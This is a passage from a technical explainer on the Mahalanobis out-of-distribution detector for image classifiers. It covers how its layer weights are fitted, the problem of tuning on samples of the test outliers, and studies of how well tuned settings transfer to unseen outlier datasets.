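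### Fitting the weights

Lee and colleagues fit the weights on a small validation set that contains both familiar images and outliers. The inputs to the logistic regression are the layer scores $M_1(x),\dots,M_L(x)$ of each image. Familiar images have the label $t=1$ and outliers the label $t=0$. The regression models the probability that an image is familiar as

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-b-\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)\right)},$$

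where $b$ is a constant. It chooses $b$ and the weights to minimize the average loss over the $n$ validation images,

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[t_i\log p(x_i)+(1-t_i)\log\bigl(1-p(x_i)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Confident mistakes add more to the sum. An outlier with $p=0.5$ adds 0.69, and one with $p=0.99$ adds 4.6. Software often also includes a penalty on large weights.

Lee and colleagues give the detector's output as the weighted sum in one place and as the output of the regression in another. The choice does not affect the reported measures, because $p(x)$ rises whenever the sum rises, so both put the images in the same order whatever the value of $b$.

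If the score at layer $\ell$ rises by 1 while the other scores stay the same, the odds that the image is familiar are multiplied by $e^{\alpha_\ell}$. Closeness to the training classes at that layer therefore counts toward familiarity if the weight is positive, as expected, but against it if the weight is negative, given the other layers' scores. Lee and colleagues describe the combination as weighted averaging, but the regression does not require the weights to be positive or to add up to 1.

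The size of a weight is hard to interpret because it depends on the scale of the layer's score. Suppose one layer has a weight of 0.09 and scores with a standard deviation of 11, while another has a weight of 0.03 and scores with a standard deviation of 32. A change of one standard deviation in either layer's score moves the sum by about 1 (0.99 and 0.96), so the layers have almost equal influence despite the threefold difference in weight. A small weight can also mean that another layer already provides the same information. The weights also depend on the noise magnitude ε, because the regression uses scores from the perturbed images.

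Lee and colleagues see the fitted weights as protection against bad layers, which should get weights near zero. Anthony and Kamnitsas gave all layers equal weight instead, and found that leaving out the last hidden layer raised the AUROC for pacemakers from 64.5% to 71.4%. But a regression can only learn which layers are bad at detecting the outliers in its validation set.

### The origin of the recipe

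The procedure comes from research on adversarial attacks. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, wanted to recognize altered images by the way their neighbors are arranged. Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, is roughly the number of dimensions that the data fill around a given point. If $r_1,\dots,r_k$ are the distances from an image to its $k$ nearest neighbors, in increasing order, the estimate is

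$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}=-\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

In a high-dimensional space, most of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so the nearest neighbors tend to be at similar distances. The estimated local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is 2.9 for two neighbors at distances 1 and 2, and 19 for two at 1.8 and 2. Ma and colleagues expected attacks to push images off the surface on which normal data lie, into regions with a higher LID.

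Ma and colleagues computed one estimate at every layer, which gave 26 numbers per image for their CIFAR-10 network, and trained a logistic regression on the results. They chose logistic regression following earlier work by Feinman and colleagues and by Carlini and Wagner on detecting attacks. Adversarial images were the positive class. The negative class included images with random noise as well as normal images, because a detector should not flag ordinary noise as an attack. They chose the number of neighbors by nested cross-validation, which selects settings on one part of the data and checks them on another.

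Lee and colleagues kept this structure and replaced the LID estimate with the Mahalanobis score. They also reversed the labels, so that familiar images are positive. Since a high LID suggests an attack and a high Mahalanobis score suggests a familiar image, the weights in both detectors should mostly be positive.

The best depth depends on both the score and the abnormal images. Ma and colleagues found that, for the strongest attack they tried on CIFAR-10, LID became useful only in the last few layers and worked best at the softmax output. Lee and colleagues found that early layers worked better for DeepFool images. The attacks and networks differ, so the two results are compatible, but neither supports a fixed rule about which layers to use.

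Ma and colleagues used the regression as a simple way to show how well LID separates attacked images from normal ones. They left robust detection across variations of an attack to future work. Fitting the same regression in a detector of unfamiliar inputs requires examples of such inputs, which by definition the user has not yet seen.

### A two-layer example

Suppose that a detector has only two layers, and that their scores for familiar images are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Outlier set A has the same distribution except that the first layer's scores are lower by 3. In outlier set B, the second layer's scores are lower by 3 instead. For weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the AUROC on set A is

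$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{3\alpha_1}{\sqrt{2(\alpha_1^2+\alpha_2^2)}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The formula for set B has $3\alpha_2$ in the numerator.

With equal numbers of familiar images and samples from set A, and enough of both, logistic regression finds the weights $\alpha_1=3$ and $\alpha_2=0$. It ignores the second layer completely, which is the best choice for set A. Set B differs from the familiar images only in the second layer, so the detector is reduced to guessing:

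| Weights (first : second) | AUROC on A | AUROC on B | TNR at 95% TPR on A | TNR at 95% TPR on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 (fitted to A) | 98.3% | 50.0% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| 3 : 1 | 97.8% | 74.9% | 88.5% | 24.3% |
| 1 : 1 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 68.3% | 68.3% |

Equal weights lower AUROC by 5 points on A and raise it by 43 on B. At a fixed threshold the tradeoff is less one-sided, because the share of A rejected falls by 23 points. By symmetry, a regression fitted to equal numbers of examples from A and B would also give equal weights. Testing on A alone would miss the unequal weights' weakness on B and make equal weights look like a mistake.

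Scores in a real network are unlikely to be independent, since each layer computes its output from the one before, and this dependence can make matters worse. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.5 and everything else is unchanged, the best weights for set A are in the ratio 1 : −0.5. The second layer carries no information about A by itself, but subtracting part of its score cancels some of the random variation in the first. The AUROC rises to 99.3% on A but falls to 11.0% on B, far below guessing, because the negative weight makes the second layer's evidence that an input is an outlier count as evidence that it is familiar. Equal weights would give 89.0% on both sets.

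### What each addition contributed in 2018

Lee and colleagues report the effect of each component for one pair, the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as outliers:

| Detector | Settings chosen with SVHN samples | TNR at 95% TPR (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | none | 32.47 | 89.88 |
| ODIN | temperature and ε | 86.55 | 96.65 |
| Mahalanobis score alone | none | 54.51 | 93.92 |
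| With input perturbation | ε | 92.26 | 98.30 |
| With layer ensemble | α | 91.45 | 98.37 |
| With both | ε and α | 96.42 | 99.14 |

Input perturbation and the layer ensemble each raise the share of outliers rejected by about 37 percentage points when used alone, but together they raise it by only 42, so their benefits overlap. Adding perturbation to the ensemble still cuts the share of missed outliers from 8.6% to 3.6%.

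The bare Mahalanobis score, the only one of the four Mahalanobis rows with no tuning on SVHN, is 32 points behind ODIN, which was tuned on SVHN. That comparison is unfair to the bare score, just as comparing the full detector with the softmax baseline is unfair to the baseline. It is fairer to compare the bare score with softmax confidence, since neither has anything to tune, and the bare score is 22 points ahead. The Mahalanobis version that perturbs the input can be compared more fairly with ODIN, since both use a step size chosen on SVHN samples. It beats ODIN by almost 6 points, even though ODIN also had a temperature to tune. The distance therefore appears to be a better starting point than softmax confidence on this pair, but by much less than the gap between the baseline's 32.47% and the full detector's 96.42% suggests.

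A third reviewer of Lee and colleagues' paper asked whether the gain came from the Mahalanobis distance, the use of internal features, the combination of layers or the logistic regression. The reviewer also asked whether anyone had tried the Euclidean distance with the same combination of layers. After reading the authors' response, the reviewer still wanted more controlled experiments, especially because the improvement over earlier detectors was so large.

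The published ablation treats the layers and the regression as one component, so it can't show how much of the 37 points comes from using more layers and how much from fitting the weights to SVHN. An ensemble with fixed weights would separate the two. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) provides some evidence that extra layers help without fitting. In its tests on text classifiers, with no outliers for tuning, adding up the layers' Mahalanobis scores consistently beat a baseline that used only the last layer.

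The comparison with LID partly controls for the regression. To detect attacks, Lee and colleagues computed scores at the ends of blocks for each method and combined them with a logistic regression. The Mahalanobis detector had the higher AUROC in 23 of 24 combinations of network, dataset and attack. On the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it reached 95.8% against an attack by Carlini and Wagner, while LID reached 82.2%. A regression over several layers is therefore not enough by itself to produce the Mahalanobis results. But only the Mahalanobis detector perturbed its inputs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the distance.

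### Whether the ensemble beats a single layer

The ensemble's results differ between later benchmarks. In *OpenMIBOOD* it came first among 24 detectors, with an average AUROC of 96.1% on outliers that resemble the training images, compared with 78.6% for the penultimate layer alone. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark of natural images, the ensemble did worse than the single layer on all four training datasets. For CIFAR-10, using the ensemble lowered the AUROC from 84.2% to 60.4% on similar outliers and from 89.7% to 73.9% on more distant ones.

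Such a loss needs explaining, because the ensemble can match the single layer by giving every other layer a weight of zero. One possible explanation is that the validation outliers differed too much from the test outliers, as in the two-layer example. That doesn't fully explain the CIFAR-10 result, however, because the validation outliers in *OpenOOD v1.5* came from 20 classes of TinyImageNet, and the similar outliers in the test included other TinyImageNet classes.

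Krumpl and colleagues tested the ensemble with the same type of network on CIFAR-10 and found the opposite, with the ensemble reaching an AUROC of 91.8% against 88.7% for the single layer. Their figure for the ensemble is an average over similar, distant and extreme outliers. If the scores for similar and distant outliers are taken from *OpenOOD v1.5*, that average can't exceed 78%, even with a perfect score on extreme outliers. The disagreement therefore can't be explained by the inclusion of extreme outliers, and probably comes from differences in how the two teams implemented or fitted the ensemble.

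Krumpl and colleagues also saw the ensemble fail on ImageNet, where its AUROC was 54.4%, compared with 89.8% for the single layer. They attribute this to weights that depend too heavily on the outliers used to fit them. The ensemble was slightly behind the single layer on industrial images (93.8% against 95.3%) and far ahead on medical images (98.4% against 83.5%).

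## Tuning on samples of the outliers to be detected

For their main results, Lee and colleagues chose the noise magnitude ε and the layer weights α using images from the same outlier dataset on which they then tested the detector. They tuned and tested on different images, so the results are reasonable estimates of its performance on further images from those datasets. But a detector in use will encounter outliers that nobody sampled beforehand, and the results may be a poor guide to how well it detects them.

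### The 2018 protocol

For each of the 18 pairs of network and outlier dataset, Lee and colleagues set aside a validation set of 1,000 in-distribution images and 1,000 outliers. They used it to pick ε from the list of eleven values and to fit α by logistic regression, with nested cross-validation inside the validation set. They had to fit α separately for each value of ε. In the detector, only ε and α depend on outliers.

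As Hsu and colleagues note, this procedure produces a separate set of weights for every outlier dataset. The three results for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 therefore belong to three detectors, one each for SVHN, TinyImageNet and LSUN. A user would have to pick one before the first input arrives. Running all three and rejecting whatever any of them rejects would avoid the choice but cause more false alarms. If each detector accepts 95% of familiar images, the three together could reject from 5% to 15% of them.

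The protocol follows ODIN's, for which Liang and colleagues also held out 1,000 images from each outlier dataset to choose the temperature and ε. They tried tuning sets of 200 to 2,000 images and found that ODIN's false positive rate stabilized above about 1,000.

### What separate tuning images guard against

A detector tested on the same images used to tune it would score better for fitting the peculiarities of those images. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) raises this concern about another detector, whose developers used the CIFAR validation images both to choose its settings and to build the test. Lee and colleagues avoided this by keeping their validation set separate from the test images.

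When a detector is tuned on other images from the test dataset, as they did, each SVHN image in the test is new to it, but its settings already reflect how pictures of house numbers differ from the training images. Individual images have little effect in samples of this size. If a detector rejects 90% of one kind of outlier, the rejection rate measured on a sample of 1,000 has a standard error of about one percentage point. Leaving a kind of outlier out of the sample can make a much larger difference.

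Some researchers instead train the network on outliers unrelated to the test. In outlier exposure, they fine-tune the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes for images from a large auxiliary collection. *Why Should We Combine Training and Post-Training Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Papadopoulos, Shaikh and Rajati, 2019) describes a variant that keeps both the auxiliary images and the synthetic images used to choose settings disjoint from the test outliers. Disjoint datasets can still contain similar images, but at least the test outliers are not used to build the detector.

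When Papadopoulos and colleagues combined their variant with the Mahalanobis detector, they gave up this separation. The Mahalanobis detector needed outlier samples for tuning, so they used the same samples to choose the settings of their own training method.

### The objection, premise by premise

The argument against the 2018 protocol has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In use, nobody knows in advance which outliers will arrive.
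2. Lee and colleagues fitted ε and α to the outlier dataset used in each test.
3. Settings fitted to one kind of outlier need not suit another.
4. The reported figures therefore do not estimate performance on unknown outliers.

Outliers are usually unknown in advance, and Lee and colleagues accept that tuning ODIN on them is "often impossible" for this reason. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, add that what counts as an outlier depends on the trained model as well as the kind of data, so a representative sample is hard to assemble. Realistic examples can also be expensive to collect or too sensitive to use.

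The protocol tunes input perturbation and layer weighting on samples of the outliers to be detected, but this does not affect results for the Mahalanobis score alone.

Most of the disagreement is about whether settings tuned on one kind of outlier work on another. Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, concede that a wrong guess about the outliers would do no harm if the settings worked equally well on the ones that arrived. The two-layer example shows that a detector tuned on one set of outliers can do no better than chance on another, but it was built to show this, and whether it happens in real networks has to be tested.

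Different outlier datasets often lead to different settings. For ODIN on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues chose ε = 0.0014 for six of seven outlier datasets and zero for the seventh, a set of small crops from LSUN photographs. When they trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-100, the values ranged from 0.0018 to 0.0038, with the largest for the LSUN crops. These differences are only suggestive, because a detector might do almost as well with 0.0018 as with 0.0038.

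A better test is to tune a detector on outlier dataset A and compare its performance on dataset B with that of a detector tuned on B and an untuned one. If the detector tuned on A does nearly as well as the one tuned on B, the settings carry over and the objection is much weaker. If it does worse than the untuned detector, tuning on A has hurt detection on B.

The two datasets also need to differ enough. The TinyImageNet and LSUN images in the 2018 tests share resizing artifacts, so success on one after tuning on the other would be weak evidence that the detector works on a new kind of outlier. Experiments of this type have produced conflicting results. Liang and colleagues judged the choice of tuning outliers unimportant for ODIN, while Techapanurak and colleagues found the Mahalanobis detector unstable when they changed the tuning dataset.

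If settings do not carry over reliably, the conclusion follows, but it is fairly narrow. It does not imply that the detector works badly on unknown outliers, only that the 2018 figures do not show how well it works on them. They are closer to a ceiling. Write $A(\theta,D)$ for the AUROC on outlier dataset $D$ of a detector with settings $\theta$, meaning its ε and α together. Averaging the best result on each of $K$ datasets can never give less than the best average that a single detector can reach:

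$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_\theta A(\theta,D_k)\;\ge\;\max_\theta\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}A(\theta,D_k).$$

The 2018 protocol only approximates the left side, because it chooses the settings from a sample and its regression minimizes its own loss instead of maximizing AUROC. A user with one detector can reach at most the right side, even with examples of all $K$ kinds of outlier to tune on. In the two-layer example with independent scores, tuning separately for sets A and B gives an AUROC of 98.3% on each, but no single pair of weights averages more than 93.3% across the two sets. A ceiling is still useful for research, since it indicates how much information about the outliers the layer scores contain.

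### Replies to the objection

Lee and colleagues tuned both ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on samples of the test outliers, so neither had an advantage in the data available. But the samples may not have helped both equally. Tuning ODIN meant choosing among 44 combinations of temperature and ε. The Mahalanobis detector had no temperature, but tuning it also involved fitting a continuous weight for every layer at each ε. A detector with more adjustable settings can be fitted more closely to the samples, so equal access to them can favor it.

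Mondal and colleagues got results consistent with this when they compared several ways of tuning detectors without real outliers. Their own method was consistently better for detectors with many parameters, but all the methods gave similar results for detectors with few.

Access to the test outliers doesn't seem to explain the Mahalanobis detector's lead over ODIN. When Lee and colleagues tuned both detectors on outlier samples, the Mahalanobis detector rejected an average of 94.7% of outliers at 95% TPR over the 18 pairs, and ODIN rejected 72.0%. When they tuned both on adversarial samples instead, the averages were 86.2% and 60.9%, so the lead grew slightly, from 22.7 to 25.3 points. The flexible weights could still have helped the Mahalanobis detector in both cases.

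Equal access to outlier samples does not justify the comparison with softmax confidence, which has nothing to tune. Softmax confidence rejected 48.1% of outliers on average. The Mahalanobis detector's lead over it fell from 46.6 points with outlier tuning to 38.1 points with adversarial tuning, which is still large.

Another possible defense is that the tuning fitted very few numbers. A 34-layer ResNet has 16 residual blocks, so even with one weight per block, the regression would fit only 17 numbers, including the constant, to 2,000 images. This is a good reason to expect the results to hold for new images from the same datasets, but a much weaker one for other outliers. In the two-layer example, whether the detector worked on set B depended on a single number, the ratio of the weights.

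Some users have examples of the outliers they expect. A hospital might have a folder of X-rays from a scanner that its classifier was not trained on, and want to know how well a detector tuned on some of them would catch the rest. The 2018 protocol measures this directly. But the hospital could also train an ordinary classifier to distinguish the X-rays in the folder from the training data, so the detector should be compared with such a classifier. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) evaluates a classifier of this kind, but not the Mahalanobis detector. The hospital would presumably also want to catch images that resemble neither the training data nor the folder, and the protocol does not estimate how well the detector would do on those.

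Lee and colleagues themselves acknowledged that outliers would not be available for validation in practice. They reported adversarially tuned results beside the outlier-tuned ones for every pair, so readers can see how much tuning on outliers helped, which many papers do not allow. However, the comparison with ODIN that they highlight in their introduction uses outlier tuning, as does their ablation. They also write that the detector maintains its performance when tuned without outliers. That is fair for most pairs but too generous overall, since TNR falls by 8.5 points on average and by 50 points in the worst case.

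### Reviewer 2 and later critics

Reviewer 2, one of the three NIPS reviewers of the submission by Lee and colleagues, made the objection before the paper appeared. The reviewer wrote that the whole evaluation should assume no knowledge of what the outliers or the adversarial attack look like, and argued that with this knowledge the task becomes "a typical toy problem of two class classification". The reviewer accepted that earlier work had used the same setup, but thought the practice should now change.

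The description is accurate for the last stage of the detector, since a logistic regression trained on familiar images and outliers is a two-class classifier. It is less accurate for the detector as a whole, because the network, the class means and the covariances come from familiar data alone, and a classifier that receives only one distance per layer is far less flexible than one trained on the images.

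Reviewer 2 also called the adversarially tuned results "pretty interesting" because performance fell only a little, but wanted the paper to discuss them better and give them more prominence. After reading the authors' response, the reviewer praised the method's simplicity and its detection results but still asked for a better experimental setup with more controlled experiments.

Shafaei and colleagues made a similar argument about the whole field. A detector's accept-or-reject rule is a binary classifier, and if developers fit it to one outlier dataset, the original problem returns when an outlier is unlike that dataset. They therefore proposed a test that uses one dataset for the familiar images, a second for the outliers used in tuning, and a third for the outliers used in testing. It repeats this for all combinations of the available datasets and averages the results.

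Later authors mostly repeated the point with different emphasis. Papadopoulos and colleagues state that the Mahalanobis detector requires samples from the test outliers' distribution. This overstates the requirement, because the 2018 paper had already shown another way to tune the detector. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) treats adversarial tuning as more realistic and, for detectors that need tuning, considers only results obtained that way. Its sequel, *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020), argues that even a developer who has outlier samples should be wary of tuning on them, because it makes the detector overfit to that type of outlier and can produce over-optimistic estimates.

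The practice Reviewer 2 wanted to end is still common. Mondal and colleagues write that detectors often rely on ad hoc tuning datasets, typically with TinyImageNet, MNIST and SVHN as the outliers for networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. In their experiments, changing the tuning dataset could change which detector performed best.

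## Whether settings tuned on one outlier dataset work on another

Settings tuned on one outlier dataset can work almost perfectly on another, or do worse than a detector with no tuning. Kamoi and Kobayashi tuned the full 2018 detector on SVHN images and tested it on LSUN images. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 98.4%, compared with 99.3% after tuning on LSUN itself. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, it was 43.4%, compared with 98.2%. Tuning on TinyImageNet or LSUN images carried over to SVHN much better. Based on experiments with related detectors, Lee and Kang (2026) suggest in *Dataset identity, not novelty* that such losses occur because fitting a detector to example outliers partly trains it to recognize the dataset they came from.

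### A test with three datasets

The three-dataset test of Shafaei and colleagues measures this kind of transfer, because the test outliers come from a different dataset than the development outliers. To test softmax confidence, for example, they train a classifier on images from the familiar dataset and choose the confidence threshold that best separates these images from the development outliers. They then measure how accurately the same threshold separates new images from the familiar dataset from the test outliers. Both groups count equally, so random guessing is right half the time.

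The datasets ranged from handwritten digits to photographs, with random noise as another kind of outlier, and gave 308 combinations of three. Shafaei and colleagues also ran the usual evaluation, in which the development and test outliers come from the same dataset, on 46 pairs. An ordinary binary classifier trained on familiar images and outliers was nearly perfect on the pairs but only 68% accurate on the combinations of three. ODIN was the best method on the more complex images, but its average accuracy was still below 80%. The usual evaluation was generally most misleading for methods with more freedom to fit the development outliers.

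Part of the loss may come from the threshold, which had to be set for every method using the development outliers. A threshold halfway between the familiar images and some very distant outliers will accept closer outliers, even if they score below almost every familiar image. AUROC and TNR at 95% TPR avoid this problem because neither uses outliers to set a threshold.

Shafaei and colleagues cited the Mahalanobis detector but did not test it. Techapanurak and colleagues tested it with several more outlier datasets, measuring AUROC instead of accuracy, and found its performance unstable.

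### The 2018 detector on unseen outliers

Kamoi and Kobayashi's tests show where the detector fails. They tuned it on one outlier dataset and measured its AUROC on the other two. They used both input perturbation and the layer ensemble, based their code on that of Lee and colleagues, and chose ε from the same eleven values. The table compares these AUROCs, in percent, with those from tuning on the test dataset itself and with the 2018 figures for softmax confidence, which needs no tuning.

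| Network and training set | Test outliers | Tuned on the test dataset | Tuned on SVHN | Tuned on TinyImageNet | Tuned on LSUN | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 98.3 | – | 97.8 | 97.9 | 89.9 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 99.0 | 96.5 | – | 98.9 | 94.1 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 99.3 | 98.4 | 99.3 | – | 95.4 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 97.1 | – | 91.6 | 92.0 | 82.7 |
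| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 97.4 | 71.9 | – | 97.5 | 71.7 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 97.9 | 68.8 | 97.9 | – | 70.8 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.1 | – | 96.3 | 96.1 | 89.9 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 99.5 | 87.8 | – | 99.4 | 91.0 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 99.7 | 86.1 | 99.7 | – | 91.0 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 98.4 | – | 90.9 | 92.5 | 79.5 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 98.2 | 58.4 | – | 98.0 | 77.2 |
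| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 98.2 | 43.4 | 98.4 | – | 75.8 |

TinyImageNet and LSUN are almost interchangeable for tuning, but this is weak evidence that settings transfer between datasets, because the two share resizing artifacts. Testing on SVHN with settings tuned on either of them is more informative. The detector scored 0.4 to 7.5 points lower than when tuned on SVHN itself, but still beat softmax confidence by 6 to 13 points.

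In the opposite direction, with tuning on SVHN, the detector did worse than softmax confidence in five of eight cases, and worse than guessing in one of those five. But with networks trained on SVHN, Kamoi and Kobayashi could tune on any of the three outlier datasets and still get an AUROC of at least 98.6% on the other two, presumably because photographs differ so much from house numbers that many settings work.

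These tests do not separate the effects of ε and the layer weights. However, ODIN, which has no layer weights, also did worse on TinyImageNet when tuned on SVHN. On the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, its AUROC on TinyImageNet was 87.6% with tuning on TinyImageNet and 57.0% with tuning on SVHN. A poor choice of temperature and ε can therefore greatly reduce AUROC even without layer weights. This result conflicts with Liang and colleagues' view that the choice of tuning outliers is unimportant for ODIN. One possible reason is that Kamoi and Kobayashi allowed values of ε up to 0.2, while Liang and colleagues stopped at 0.004.

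The choice of perturbation size ε might also explain why the Mahalanobis detector transfers better in one direction than the other. In *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, input perturbation helped when the outliers came from SVHN but hurt when they came from LSUN or TinyImageNet. If the same is true here, a detector tuned on SVHN would apply a perturbation that hurts detection on LSUN and TinyImageNet, while one tuned on TinyImageNet would apply none and only miss the benefit on SVHN.

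Kamoi and Kobayashi also tried adding ODIN's score as an input to the logistic regression, because they had concluded that the two detectors use different information. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with tuning on SVHN, this raised the AUROC from 87.8% to 98.3% on TinyImageNet and from 86.1% to 98.4% on LSUN. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose only to 65.5% on TinyImageNet and 51.9% on LSUN. The extra input gives the regression another weight to fit, so fitting more weights to the tuning outliers does not always make transfer worse, and what the inputs measure also matters.

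### Measuring how much of a gain carries over

Lee and Kang, who did not work on the 2018 paper, studied this question systematically. A detector that does well on new images from the tuning dataset may only have learned to recognize that dataset. Techapanurak and colleagues noticed that the cropped TinyImageNet and LSUN images released with ODIN have a black frame two pixels wide, which a detector could learn to spot. Such a detector would do well on other images from the same collection but might be useless elsewhere.

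To measure the effect, Lee and Kang split the familiar images into halves $A$ and $B$, and each outlier dataset $t$ into halves $t_a$ and $t_b$. They then fit a detector in two ways and compare the AUROCs:

- In the within protocol, they fit the detector on $A$ and $t_a$. Its AUROC on $B$ and $t_b$ is $w(t)$.
- In the hold-out protocol, they fit it on $A$ and the first halves of all the other outlier datasets. Its AUROC, again on $B$ and $t_b$, is $h(t)$.

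The inflation is the average difference over the set $T$ of outlier datasets:

$$I=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\bigl(w(t)-h(t)\bigr).$$

Both protocols use the same test images and the same familiar images for fitting, so the difference in results comes from the outliers used for fitting. Lee and colleagues' main results in 2018 used a within protocol, where the outliers for fitting and testing come from the same dataset.

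Lee and Kang used 11 public networks trained on ImageNet, with five outlier datasets. They also used six architectures trained on CIFAR-100, with six outlier datasets. They fitted what they call combiners, which turn several measurements of an image into one score. One combiner uses 13 measurements, or channels, such as the distance to the nearest class, the variance of the distances to all classes and the gap between the two highest logits. Another uses every penultimate-layer feature. The linear versions are ridge discriminants, linear classifiers with a penalty on large weights.

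A simpler detector takes the distance to the nearest class and subtracts a multiple of the variance of the class distances. The multiple is the only constant to choose. For comparison, Lee and Kang use the logarithm of the nearest distance minus the logarithm of that variance, a score with nothing to fit. The table gives average AUROCs and the inflation in percentage points. Because the AUROCs are rounded, the difference between them can differ from the listed inflation by 0.01.

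| Detector | ImageNet: within | Held out | Inflation | CIFAR-100: within | Held out | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 89.13 | 89.13 | 0.00 | 80.84 | 80.84 | 0.00 |
| One constant, chosen on a designated validation dataset | 89.40 | 89.41 | −0.02 | 80.74 | 80.73 | 0.01 |
| One constant, chosen on the target dataset | 89.91 | 89.39 | 0.52 | 82.28 | 80.75 | 1.53 |
| 13 channels, linear | 92.09 | 90.15 | 1.94 | 85.23 | 80.42 | 4.80 |
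| 13 channels, neural network | 93.37 | 89.84 | 3.53 | 87.62 | 79.77 | 7.85 |
| All penultimate features, linear | 98.91 | 91.65 | 7.26 | 94.51 | 74.70 | 19.82 |

On ImageNet, the linear fit to all features seems to improve on the reference by almost 10 points, but the gain shrinks to 2.5 points when the target dataset is new. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of almost 14 points becomes a loss of 6. The drops are larger at a fixed threshold, where the share of outliers that this fit rejects at 95% TPR falls from 95.0% to 64.7% on ImageNet and from 73.8% to 20.2% on CIFAR-100.

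Choosing one constant on a designated validation dataset does not inflate results on average. The validation dataset is also one of the test datasets, so this only partly tests transfer, but the other four datasets for ImageNet and five for CIFAR-100 were not used to choose the constant. The constant also brought little benefit, since the reference score does about as well without one.

Adding fitted parameters made little difference to performance on new outliers. On ImageNet, Lee and Kang kept the 13 channels fixed and replaced the linear combiner with neural networks of increasing size, from 153 to about 540,000 parameters. The inflation rose from 1.94 points for the linear combiner to 3.55 for the largest network, while the AUROC on new outliers fell only from 90.15% to 89.81%. The extra parameters mostly improved detection of the outlier dataset used for fitting.

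### A formula for the inflation

Lee and Kang derive a formula for a combiner that gives each image a weighted sum of its inputs, $w^{\top}v$. Suppose the inputs $v$ have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for familiar images and for every outlier dataset. Let $\Delta_t$ be the mean of the inputs for familiar images minus their mean for outlier dataset $t$, which is called the displacement. The combiner separates the two groups by

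$$d'=\frac{w^{\top}\Delta_t}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}},$$

the difference between their average scores in standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt2)$, with Φ as in the two-layer example.

The within protocol fits the weights to dataset $t$. The weights with the largest separation are $w=\Sigma^{-1}\Delta_t$, and substituting them gives

$$d'_{\text{within}}=\frac{\Delta_t^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta_t}{\sqrt{\Delta_t^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta_t}}=\sqrt{\Delta_t^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta_t}=\lVert\Delta_t\rVert.$$

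This length is itself a Mahalanobis distance, between the average inputs of the two groups. In the hold-out protocol, the fit sees only the other datasets. Their average displacement is $\bar\Delta$, with each dataset weighted by its number of images, so the fitted weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\bar\Delta$. Write $\theta_t$ for the angle between $\bar\Delta$ and $\Delta_t$, measured with the same matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ as the lengths. Then

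$$d'_{\text{hold-out}}=\frac{\bar\Delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta_t}{\lVert\bar\Delta\rVert}=\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\cos\theta_t,$$

and the difference between the protocols is

$$d'_{\text{within}}-d'_{\text{hold-out}}=\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta_t).$$

If the new outliers differ from familiar images in the same direction as the old ones, the cosine is 1 and tuning on the old outliers works as well as tuning on the new ones. If the directions are at right angles, the cosine is 0 and the detector does no better than chance, as in the two-layer example with independent scores. Suppose the displacement has length 2.5, so the within protocol gives an AUROC of 96.1%. The AUROC on the new dataset is then 94.4% with a cosine of 0.9 and 76.0% with a cosine of 0.4.

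Lee and Kang compared the formula's predictions with the measured differences for 274 combinations of an ImageNet network and a set of inputs. The rank correlation was 0.973, and the actual difference was between three-quarters and five-thirds of the predicted one across the range of fits. This strongly supports the formula as a description of linear combiners. The formula removes the need to run the hold-out protocol, but computing $\Delta_t$ still requires a sample from dataset $t$, so it cannot predict how well a detector will handle outliers that nobody has collected.

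### Why inputs that reveal the nearest class inflate more

The angle depends heavily on whether the combiner's inputs reveal which class an image is closest to. Suppose a network has three classes, and a familiar image is typically at distance 2 from its own class and 10 from the other two. Outliers in dataset A are at distances 5, 10 and 10 from classes 1, 2 and 3, while those in dataset B are at distances 10, 5 and 10. If the combiner receives the distances in class order, it can learn from A that images fairly close to class 1 are suspicious. This helps little with B, whose outliers are fairly close to class 2.

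If each image's distances are sorted from smallest to largest before they reach the combiner, a familiar image becomes 2, 10, 10, and an outlier from either dataset becomes 5, 10, 10. The two displacements are identical, so their cosine is 1. The combiner can learn only that outliers are farther from their nearest class, which works equally well on A and B.

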